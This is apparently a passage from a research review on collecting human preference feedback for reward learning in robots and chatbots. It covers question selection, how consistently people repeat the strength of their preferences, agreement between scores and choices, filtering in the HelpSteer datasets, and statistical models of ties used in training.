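| Correlation of learned and programmed reward, delivery | .78 | .57 | .38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The correlations were significantly higher with CRED, except in the comparison with random routes on the coffee task. CRED also learned faster from simulated users, who find every question equally easy to read, so much of the gain probably came from more informative questions rather than more accurate answers.

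One result suggests that ease matters too. In simulated deliveries, random routes in random scenes were competitive with CRED, but they did worse with people. Tung and colleagues report that people found these routes harder to interpret. The simulations ran for more than six questions, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested the choice of pairs separately from a hint about what to look at. Their robot arm had to carry a mug upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and a person. Earlier demonstrations had left one of these goals unclear, such as how far to stay from the laptop. In two of the four conditions, the software discarded its unreliable estimate for the unclear goal, so its questions focused on that goal. In two, participants saw a message with the name of the goal and a request to focus on it.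 Twelve people went through all four combinations, with ten questions for each of two tasks.

Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < .001), and each helped more when the other was present (p < .01). Only the message made the questions feel easier and reduced workload (both p < .01). Targeting the unclear goal left workload unchanged (p = .985), whereas people in the other study found CRED's pairs easier. A likely reason is that each of CRED's routes makes sense for some kind of user, while Merker and colleagues took their pairs from a stock of randomly distorted movements. Targeting changed only which of those movements people saw.

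The message also changed how the learning software interpreted the answers. The software assumed that people who saw the message had judged only the named goal, whereas without the message it had to allow for the chance that someone rejected a run for another reason, such as the mug tilting. Not everyone liked the message. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another preferred to balance the goals without help.

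The hint helped real people more than simulated users, who weighed every goal correctly without it. People may have benefited because they find it hard to weigh four goals at once. In the simulations, hints without targeted questions eventually led to worse results than ordinary questions, because answers about one goal don't show how to balance it against the others. The advantage for people might also fade after more than ten questions, as it did in some simulations. In the study with people, Merker and colleagues specified for the software which goal was unclear. A robot that had to identify that goal itself might direct people's attention to the wrong one.

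### When a formula marks the answers

Three of these studies compared people's answers, or what a robot learned from them, with a reward the researchers had programmed. That is a fair test only if the person's preferences match the programmed reward. In CRED's delivery task, the researchers told participants that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might be less energy-efficient. The reward formula, which participants didn't see, subtracted 1 point per unit of distance and a further 5 on asphalt, 2 on grass or 0.1 on concrete.

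Suppose two routes are each three units long. Route A crosses one unit of asphalt and two of concrete, and route B crosses only grass.

- Route A: −3 − 5 − 0.2 = −8.2
- Route B: −3 − 6 = −9

The formula ranks A above B, but a participant who follows the instruction to avoid asphalt will pick B. The learned reward will then match the formula less well, although the participant did nothing wrong. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outlying results on the coffee task came from people who hadn't followed the instructions. They may be right, but we can't tell from a mismatch with the formula whether someone was careless or read the task differently.

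The same caution applies to the error rates in the group-comparison study. Kompatscher and colleagues told participants to judge mainly by how far the robot moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker if two robots were "roughly tied". Two careful people could disagree about what counts as roughly tied, and the formula would mark at least one of them wrong.

Scripted judges are built to agree with the formula. In the main experiments of *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a program judges the clips by their true reward. The robot starts with a rough guess at the reward, such as how close its gripper is to the target, and learns a correction from the preferences. Cao and colleagues argue that the initial guess makes clips easier for people to judge, because the robot heads for its goal from early on. Experiments with a scripted judge can't test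 that claim, because the program compares two clips of aimless movement as accurately as two clips of nearly finished tasks.

Here too, repeating questions would help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Lyu and colleagues repeated questions without a formula, and the studies that had a formula relied on it instead of repeating questions. Using both, researchers could count how many "errors" people repeat when asked again.

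### Comparing these effects with the answer scale

The slider experiments with simulated drivers allow the fairest comparison, because Wilde and colleagues varied both the answer format and the choice of pairs. After ten questions about random pairs, replacing the three-way choice with a slider improved alignment by .15. Keeping the three-way choice but selecting pairs by information gain improved it by the same amount. Making both changes improved it by .29, nearly the sum of the separate gains.

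With people, the slider improved predictions of later answers more than choosing better pairs did, but participants' ratings of the final trajectory rose only with better pairs.

The display's effect can only be estimated roughly. If all the FARPLS pairs had been equally hard, slip rates of 12% and 6% would mean that people's impressions were about a third noisier with the plain display. A 25% increase in noise would be enough to cancel a slider's advantage on close pairs. A better display could therefore help about as much as a finer scale, provided that people saw the runs more clearly and didn't just get easier repeats.

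A project could make both improvements, and they might reinforce each other. Someone who can see exactly how hard the can hit the table should find it easier to say how much worse that run was. But none of the display studies asked for a degree of preference, so we don't know whether people would use a slider more precisely with a better display.

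## Repeat judgements and rater agreement: is stated strength reliable?

Few robotics studies have tested whether people give the same degree of preference when asked again, so most of the evidence comes from people judging language models' written answers. These studies show that people often change their judgements, especially when the two answers are close in quality. Strong preferences may well be more repeatable than slight ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than the published figures suggest.

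### Scores against choices

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether scores and choices agree on which of two chatbot answers is better. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 13 workers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs, choosing the better one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them. The table shows how often each combination of results occurred.

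| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, which the paper's abstract rounds to 60%. (The introduction gives 58% for people, but that is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also judged the answers.) Only 14.2% of the pairs were reversals, in which the higher-scoring answer lost the comparison. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

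A tie in one format doesn't have to contradict a choice in the other. Two answers can both deserve a 5 out of 7 even if one is slightly better, just as two robots in RoboArena could get equal progress scores even though one had dropped the mouse. Combining the scores may also have created ties. Bansal and colleagues rounded average scores to whole numbers when they measured agreement between workers. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both counted as 5.

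Their measure of agreement between workers is also more lenient on ties, giving half a point when only one side says "equal". On that measure, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three others on 62.7% of comparisons. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as workers who used the same format did. The format may still have had some effect, because the combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's. But different people did the scoring and the comparing, so the 59.4% also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

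*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, shows a similar gap between strict and lenient counts of agreement. Two people who compared the same ideas gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time, but favoured opposite sides only 10% of the time.

The reversals are still a problem. In Bansal and colleagues' study, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time, compared with about half the time if the answers had been unrelated. Close pairs explain part of this, since the scores in a pair differed by 1.28 points on average when the winners differed and by 1.58 when they matched.

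People also seem to have applied different standards when scoring answers than when comparing them. In one example, the language model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", and neither answer contained a blank. The raters gave the first answer a 4 for following some of the rules and the second a 2 for breaking most of them. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

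Bansal and colleagues also collected scores from 1 to 7 for both answers in a pair shown together, and compared them with the original separate scores. The two sets gave different results for 58% of the 500 pairs. Both used the same seven-point scale, so a difference in scale can't explain the disagreement. But the appendix doesn't specify whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the new scores, or how many of the differences involved ties. The test also needed a baseline for how often repeating the separate scores would change the result. If that happened for 50% of pairs, showing the answers together would account for only a small part of the 58%.

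The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the results instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores. This is a good reason to be cautious about the slider study with the drink-serving robot, because all the held-out questions in its main test used a slider.

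### When the same people use both formats

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that one person can choose A over B and still rate B higher (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same people both to choose and to rate. No one appears to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' experiment this way with chatbot answers. A dataset from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) could help, since it contains 31,250 human judgements of open-ended answers, some as scores from 1 to 5 and some as strong or weak preferences.

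In the closest recent study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert judged one type of painting, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, with three-way choices between pairs. Zhao and colleagues also converted the scores into choices to compare the formats on the same pairs. All five experts judging a pair agreed in 42.4% of cases when they compared the works directly, and in 28.7% when the choices came from their scores.

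Experts used the score scale very differently, even though they could all look at reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.65, and one expert gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they took about 108 hours in total, against 7 hours for the scores.

Zhao and colleagues mainly measured agreement between experts, so their results don't replace the 59.4%. They say the same annotators used both formats in the earlier study, but it used separate groups. Zhao and colleagues also repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten other pairs in between. Experts gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of the repeats.

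In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project, annotators read two chatbot answers, scored each from 1 to 5, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at .90 with the stated preference. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still had an overall winner, which fits the idea that a five-point scale is too coarse to separate similar answers.

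As in RoboArena, the same person gave both judgements one after the other, so the .90 is probably higher than independent judgements would give. The figure also excludes the pairs with the widest disagreement. Still, people used the grades in a sensible order. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point, and strong ones mostly with three or four.

### The same question three days later

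*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, tests stated strength most directly. Participants saw two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. They chose between "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgements.

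| First answer | Preferred the same side again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference of 15 percentage points looks large, but chance could easily produce it in a sample of this size. If both groups had the same true repeat rate of 68%, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/46 + 1/29)) = 0.111

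The observed difference is 15.3 percentage points (z ≈ 1.4, p ≈ .17). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point advantage for "slightly better" to a 37-point advantage for "much better". This range is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 answers as independent although they came from ten people. A study would need about 150 repeats for each grade to reliably detect a true difference of this size.

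The test counted a repeat as a success only if the participant preferred the same answer again, so a change to "about the same" counted as a failure. "Slightly better" is one step from "about the same", while "much better" is two. If people's answers occasionally shift by one step, slight preferences will fail the test more often even if people are equally careful with both grades. The published table doesn't separate ties from reversals, so we can't tell how many of the 24 failures were reversals.

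The slight preferences probably still carried some information. The original side was chosen again 58.6% of the time, whereas someone answering at random, with the study's overall 18% share of ties, would choose it again about 41% of the time. The researchers nevertheless left slight preferences out of their main experiments because 29 repeated answers showed low consistency. This reduced the data from 673 preferences to 291. Excluding slight preferences may be reasonable for a test set, where wrong labels make good models look bad. For training, it would discard many answers that are more often right than wrong.

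The test also measured only direction, so a participant who answered "much better" the first time and "slightly better" the second counted as consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat the degree itself, though for similarity instead of preference. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated 24 of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall similarity rating for 16 of the 24, and the average change was a third of a point. People can therefore repeat a coarse degree fairly well, at least when they judge similarity.

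Inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. In two datasets of human feedback on chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

### When a filter produces the agreement

If strong preferences are more reliable, they should also better predict what other people will choose. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. Votes run from −3 to +3 with no zero, and a magnitude of 1 means "slightly better", 2 "better" and 3 "much better".

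For each pair, the researchers set one vote aside and kept the pair only if all the remaining votes favoured the same answer. They averaged those votes to get a strength between 1 and 3, and checked whether the set-aside vote favoured the same answer.

| Average strength of the remaining votes | Votes set aside | On the same side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
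| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

None of the 3,929 votes in the lower two rows went the other way, which is surprising for a matter of opinion. This happened because NVIDIA filtered the votes for agreement. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the team kept only the three votes that agreed most closely. If even those three were more than 2 points apart, the team removed the pair (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

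This filter makes a contrary vote impossible in the lower two rows. If the other two votes are both +2, a vote of −1 would be 3 points away, so the pair would not be in the dataset. The same is true if the other two are +1 and +2, because −1 is still too far from the +2. A pair with a contrary vote can stay in the dataset only if that vote is −1 and the other two are both +1, a spread of 2. The average strength of the other two is then 1, which belongs in the top row.

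The published counts fit this explanation exactly. The audit got 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs. A pair with three matching votes contributes three cases, since the researchers can set aside any of them. A pair with votes of +1, +1 and −1 contributes only one, because setting aside either +1 leaves two votes that disagree. To reach 7,165, there must be 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones:

3 × 2,349 + 118 = 7,165

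Each split pair supplies one contrary vote, and 118 contrary votes out of 3,236 leave 96.35% agreement, the figure in the top row.

The 100% rates would therefore appear even if annotators had voted at random, as long as the data had gone through the same filter. We can't tell from the difference between the rows whether stronger preferences are more reproducible. The 96.35% is also hard to interpret, because the filter can remove a dissenting vote without removing the pair. With votes of +2, +2, +3 and −2, it would drop the −2 and the pair would look unanimous. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their rates apply only when the remaining annotators agree, and that 100% doesn't mean universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

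Wang, Bukharin and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to HelpSteer2, keeping the three closest votes for each task and removing the 10% of tasks where those votes were still too far apart. This raised weighted kappa from .489 to .843. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Such a filter can make sense for training, but it makes the remaining votes unsuitable for measuring how well people agree.

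When no votes are filtered out, annotators sometimes have strong preferences in opposite directions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In 11% of the pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The figure was 15% in HelpSteer2 with the removed votes restored, but there the researchers inferred a significant preference when an annotator's separate scores for the two answers differed by at least two points.

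Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these disagreements and found that people often differed over how long an answer should be, how to format it, or what an unclear question meant, so most of the disagreements don't look like carelessness. An annotator who always wants short answers may strongly prefer the short one every time, even if half of the other annotators strongly prefer the long one. Agreement between people is therefore a poor test of whether one person's stated strength of preference is reliable.

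Repeat judgements also can't show whether annotators interpret the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers perfectly while judging a different quality.

### Are the steps equal, and what do they measure?

Even a perfectly repeatable "much better" has no obvious numerical value. Researchers often code the HelpSteer grades as 1, 2 and 3, which treats the step from "slightly better" to "better" as equal to the step from "better" to "much better". Khorasani and colleagues use this coding by default, but say their audit doesn't establish equal spacing.

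We could in principle use repeat rates to estimate how much more "much better" is worth than "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, a 73.9% chance of giving the same answer twice implies an 85% chance of picking the preferred side each time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74), which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.7. The same calculation for 58.6% gives a 71% chance and a difference of about 0.9. "Much better" would then be worth almost twice as much as "slightly better", in line with coding the two grades as 2 and 1.

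But this result could easily be a coincidence, because with only 29 repeats, the true repeat rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The two grades would be equally strong at 74%, while at 50% "slightly better" would mean nothing and "much better" would be infinitely stronger.

The spacing may also depend on who is judging. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators handled general, science and coding questions, and their votes clustered around "better". Another company's annotators handled the multilingual questions and gave hedged judgements more often. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual questions were easier and the answers more alike. If training was the reason, a 2 from the first group could mean the same as a 1 from the second.

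More repeats would not show whether annotators were rating the size of the difference or how sure they were, because repeat rates, like single choices, depend only on the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. For someone rating size, a slight preference can be more reliable than a strong one. In the earlier example, such a person would say "slightly better" every time about the drop of water, but might say "much better" about the near miss with the pan and then change sides on a second viewing.

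Higher repeat rates for "much better" could mean that large differences are easier to see, or that people use the words to express confidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking separately how much better one option is and how certain the rater is, then repeating both questions. If size ratings still predicted the severity of a flaw among pairs with equal repeat rates, they would provide information that choices alone can't.

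### From reading answers to watching robots

Several features of these studies may not carry over to robot motion. People can reread any sentence of a written answer that they are unsure about. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while those who went back and forth between two answers at least twice disagreed more often. A robot's movement is over in seconds, and the people who compared cup-and-ball attempts rarely watched one twice, even with a replay button. Annotators may therefore miss a collision on the first viewing and notice it on the second, which would make judgements of robot motion less repeatable than judgements of text.

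Other differences could make robot judgements more repeatable. Many disagreements about chatbots concern length, formatting or the meaning of a question. These have no close equivalent when a robot has to put a can in a bin, and the visible goal gives people a common standard. However, the memory study took 100 candidate pairs for each person and selected the 15 with the largest differences due to memory, whereas software that teaches a robot may deliberately ask about close pairs. Slight preferences would then be more common, and people would probably change their answers more often.

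In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants saw a scene and chose, from a list, the actions that a robot should take. They answered the same 20 scenarios twice, and the software gave more weight to people whose answers were more stable. But participants didn't judge recorded movements or say how strongly they preferred one action to another.

The FARPLS study repeated questions about robot videos but didn't ask how much better the preferred video was. Its 42 participants judged 420 repeated pairs. About 300 would be enough to test for a difference as large as the one in the memory study, provided that both grades were common. A similar study with buttons for "slightly better" and "much better" could therefore test whether stronger preferences between robot videos are more repeatable, although it would need somewhat more people because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

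## The equal option: models, experiments and live votes

In Bansal and colleagues' study, scores and choices often disagreed, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other a winner. An "about equal" button can therefore change a large share of the data, and so can the way the training software handles ties.

People press the button for different reasons. The table gives four, with the drink-serving arm as the example.

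| What "equal" means | Example | What it implies about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No visible difference | The arm takes almost the same path twice | Probably close |
| Equal value despite differences | One run is quicker, the other steadier | Close, because the differences cancel out |
| Both bad | One run spills the juice, the other knocks over a pan of hot oil | Both low, but possibly far apart |
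| Not worth deciding | The annotator slightly prefers one glass position but doesn't care enough to choose | Close, with a small difference in an unknown direction |

Software that stores every tie as 0.5 treats all four alike and pulls the two rewards together. This does little harm in most cases, but after a "both bad" answer the robot may learn that spilling juice is as serious as spilling hot oil.

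Ties also differ in how much they reveal. In the earlier two-feature example, a vote for A showed only that the user's second weight was at most three times the first. An exact tie would show that it was exactly three times as large, which is as specific as a slider answer from a user whose saturation point the robot knows. If the two videos had identical features, a tie would reveal nothing about the weights. Real annotators also call options equal when they are only close, so the software needs a model of how small a difference annotators treat as a tie.

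### Two models of a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two classic extensions that add one. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967, reasoning that some judges' senses aren't sharp enough to detect small differences. In their model, a person forms a noisy impression of how much better A is than B. If the impression favours A by more than some threshold, the person picks A. If it favours B by more than the threshold, they pick B, and anything in between is a tie. With d for the reward difference rA − rB, the probabilities are:

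P(A) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(B) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(d))

P(equal) = (ν² − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The number ν (nu) represents the threshold. At ν = 1 there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. Suppose ν is 1.5. If the two behaviours are equally good, P(A) and P(B) are each 1/2.5, or 40%, which leaves 20% for ties. If A is better by 1, P(A) is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.368), or about 64%, and P(B) is 1/(1 + 1.5 × 2.718), or about 20%, which leaves about 16% for ties.

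Roger Davidson's 1970 model requires that adding a tie button leave the odds between A and B unchanged. If people pick A three times as often as B without the button, they should still do so with it. The probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to exp(d/2), exp(−d/2) and a constant c, respectively. Setting c to 0.5 gives 20% ties between equal behaviours, so the two models can be compared directly.

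| Reward difference in A's favour | Rao-Kupper: A / equal / B | Davidson: A / equal / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% / 20% / 40% | 40% / 20% / 40% |
| 1 | 64% / 16% / 20% | 60% / 18% / 22% |
| 2 | 83% / 9% / 8% | 76% / 14% / 10% |
| 3 | 93% / 4% / 3% | 86% / 10% / 4% |

In both models, ties become rarer only slowly as the difference grows, so a single "equal" is weak evidence that two behaviours are equally good. With Rao-Kupper, an "equal" answer is only 1.25 times as likely at a difference of 0 as at a difference of 1.

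The weight of a tie in training also depends on the model. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is proportional to P(A) × P(B), so a tie moves the rewards exactly as one vote for A plus one vote for B would. In Davidson's model, it is proportional to the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a vote for each. The common practice of storing a tie as 0.5 is therefore closer to Davidson's model. Someone who switches from that practice to Rao-Kupper roughly doubles the influence of every tie, perhaps without noticing.

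### What happens when people have to choose

When people must pick a winner between options they consider equal, the learned rewards may understate how strong their preferences are. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate the size of this effect in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assuming that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random when forced to break a tie.

In the example with ν = 1.5 and a difference of 1, half of the 16% who see a tie would pick A. A would then get about 72% of the votes, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry. A reward model fitted to these votes learns a difference of 0.96 instead of 1. The error is tiny here, but it grows quickly if people see more ties.

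| ν | Ties between equal behaviours | Learned difference if the true one is 1 | Learned difference if the true one is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.77 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 2.15 |

The behaviours always stay in the correct order, but their spacing changes because small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. With ν = 5, a difference that is really three times as large as another looks 3.7 times as large.

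All of this assumes that forced answers to ties are random, which is questionable. Rao and Kupper's model allows for people who lean slightly towards A but not enough to say so. If these people followed that leaning when forced to choose, the votes would match the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there would be no distortion. The table therefore shows the effect if slight leanings have no influence on forced choices, and the real effect could be anywhere between that and zero. People who see no difference might also favour, say, the video on the left, which would add a bias that neither account includes.

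A simple experiment could test the assumption by requiring annotators who answer "equal" to name a winner anyway, then showing them the same pair again later. If they named the same winner about half the time, Liu and colleagues would be right. The memory study's evidence on slight preferences suggests that people's weak leanings carry some information, but those participants could have answered "about the same" and chose not to.

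### Training language models with ties

Developers often discard ties. Chen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose developers trained only on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

To find out whether ties could be useful, Chen and colleagues built versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. For pairs with a winner, training pushes the two answers' implied rewards apart, and for ties it pushes them together. They tested these methods on translation into English and on summarising online posts. No person labelled the ties. For translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations became a pair with a winner, and the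 two with the closest scores became a tie.

Ordinary DPO performed worse when its training data included ties, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labelled as the winner. The tie-aware versions avoided this drop. They translated and summarised about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but stayed closer to the original model, which is useful because a model that moves far from its starting point can lose other abilities.

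Ties had a larger effect on the implied rewards. A model trained only on clear pairs gave one answer a much higher reward than the other in nearly every tie it hadn't seen before, typically by about 13. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference that large implies near certainty that one answer is better, although these pairs were equal by construction. With Rao-Kupper training, the typical difference was 1.3. The share of ties that the model correctly identified rose from 33% to 72%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. Leaving out ties therefore seems to be a mistake if the model is meant to learn how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better.

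Liu and colleagues also report gains in quality, but these are harder to interpret. They first adjusted DPO for the shrinkage they had predicted and trained models on an ordinary dataset of chatbot preferences without ties. A small model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% to 60% with ν = 5. A larger model trained this way won 56% of decisive comparisons against ordinary DPO when one language model judged and 54% when another did.

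If ν is 5, people should see a tie in two-thirds of equal pairs and in 19% of pairs with a difference of 3. Liu and colleagues asked two language models to find the ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other found 3,553, which is about 2% of the pairs. Either the language models labelled far too few pairs as ties, or the adjustment helped for some reason other than the one proposed in the theory.

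They also trained on these machine-labelled ties. The tie-aware method did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it won clearly when the data contained only ties. The ties-only test is extreme, since it leaves ordinary DPO with only arbitrary winners to learn from. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation, and Chen and colleagues' experiments also lack them.

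### Robots that ask easier questions

A robot that chooses its own questions can produce many ties if it chooses badly. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to learn how fast to move, given only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second because the answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

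Volume removal, the popular method for selecting questions at the time, searched for the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find that question.

Their alternative is the information-gain rule, which later robot studies, including the slider experiments, also used. It scores a question by subtracting one uncertainty from another:

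information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot is considering two equally likely kinds of user. If it shows two identical runs, both kinds pick A half the time, so the robot and the person are each uncertain by 1 bit and the gain is 0. If one kind would always pick A and the other always B, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the person has none, so the gain is 1 bit. If each kind picks its favourite only 80% of the time, the person's uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The rule therefore favours questions that the robot can't answer but the person easily can, without needing a separate measure of difficulty.

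Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with and without an "About Equal" button in simulations of four tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. They used the Rao-Kupper formulas with a fairly high threshold, equivalent to ν = 2.7. The button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning.

In such a simulation, the "About Equal" button is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers. When one run is better by 1, a simulated user without the button picks the worse run 27% of the time. With the button, this falls to 12%, but the share of correct picks also falls, from 73% to 50%, and the remaining 38% are ties. In three of the four tasks, the robot learned faster when it used these ties than when it discarded them. The button also remained useful when each simulated user had a different threshold that the robot had to learn.

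The studies with people compared the two ways of choosing questions, without offering an "About Equal" button. Fifteen people answered questions about the two simulated robots and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 forced choices per task, half selected by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < .005). After each question, they reported whether they could tell the two runs apart. For both simulated robots, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't distinguish. Participants preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < .05). We don't know how often they would have pressed "About Equal", or whether their ties would have followed the Rao-Kupper model as closely as the simulated ones did.

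### Robot studies that leave no room for ties

Seven years later, forced choices are still common in robot research. In *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), ten people compared pairs of videos of a simulated arm pressing a button or opening a door. Each person judged 50 pairs per task and had to choose one video from every pair. The clips came from four versions of the robot's policy, ranging from clumsy to expert. If the software paired them at random, about a quarter of the pairs showed two clips from the same version, and some of those were probably hard to tell apart. Robots trained on these answers did well, and the best method succeeded 86% of the time on the door task, so forced choices didn't ruin the data. But the study had no version with a tie button for comparison.

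Researchers can also discourage ties without banning them. Kompatscher and colleagues did so with their rule that the robot's height should decide when two clips were roughly tied on distance. Such a rule removes indecision, but it can make a minor criterion count as much as the main one. In the training data, a win by a few centimetres of height looks the same as a win by several metres of distance.

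A scripted judge can follow an exact rule, such as calling two runs equal if their returns differ by less than a set amount. Metz and colleagues left such pairs out of their simulated comparisons. People don't see returns, so they may strongly prefer one of two runs with the same return, for example if one is fast and jerky and the other is slow and smooth. They may also judge two runs equal when the returns differ greatly because of something hard to see, such as energy use.

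Some simulations treat ties as a defect of human labels. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), scripted users rate single runs as good or bad, and the researchers make these users more lifelike by adding five kinds of noise, one of which is called "equal". This is a reasonable test of whether a method tolerates imperfect labels, but it can't show what a robot would gain from a person who compares two different runs and finds them equally good.

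### What draws mean in live votes

The largest collection of human ties comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

Ties are more common when two chatbots are evenly matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% across the subset of those pairs where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes. In the Rao-Kupper model, a 21.1% tie rate between evenly matched chatbots corresponds to ν = 1.53, very close to the example above. At that level, forcing people to choose would shrink the learned differences by only about 4%.

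The treatment of ties also affects how many votes an evaluation seems to need. For a fairly close pair of chatbots, Lee calculated that 186 votes would be enough to detect the better one with 90% probability if ties are dropped. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raised the number to 300, and counting every tie against the same chatbot raised it to 385. (Elsewhere the paper gives 395 votes for a similarly defined pair with ties dropped, so the ratios are more useful than the numbers themselves.)

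The increase to 300 votes is probably too large. Lee appears to apply the same formula in all three cases, but counting a tie as half a win makes scores vary less from vote to vote than the formula assumes. Lee's figures imply that about 21% of the votes were ties, and correcting for this brings the total to roughly 235. A project that dropped ties would also have to collect about 235 votes to end up with 186 decisive ones, so the two methods need about the same number of votes. Counting ties against one chatbot biases the result, and collecting more votes won't fix that.

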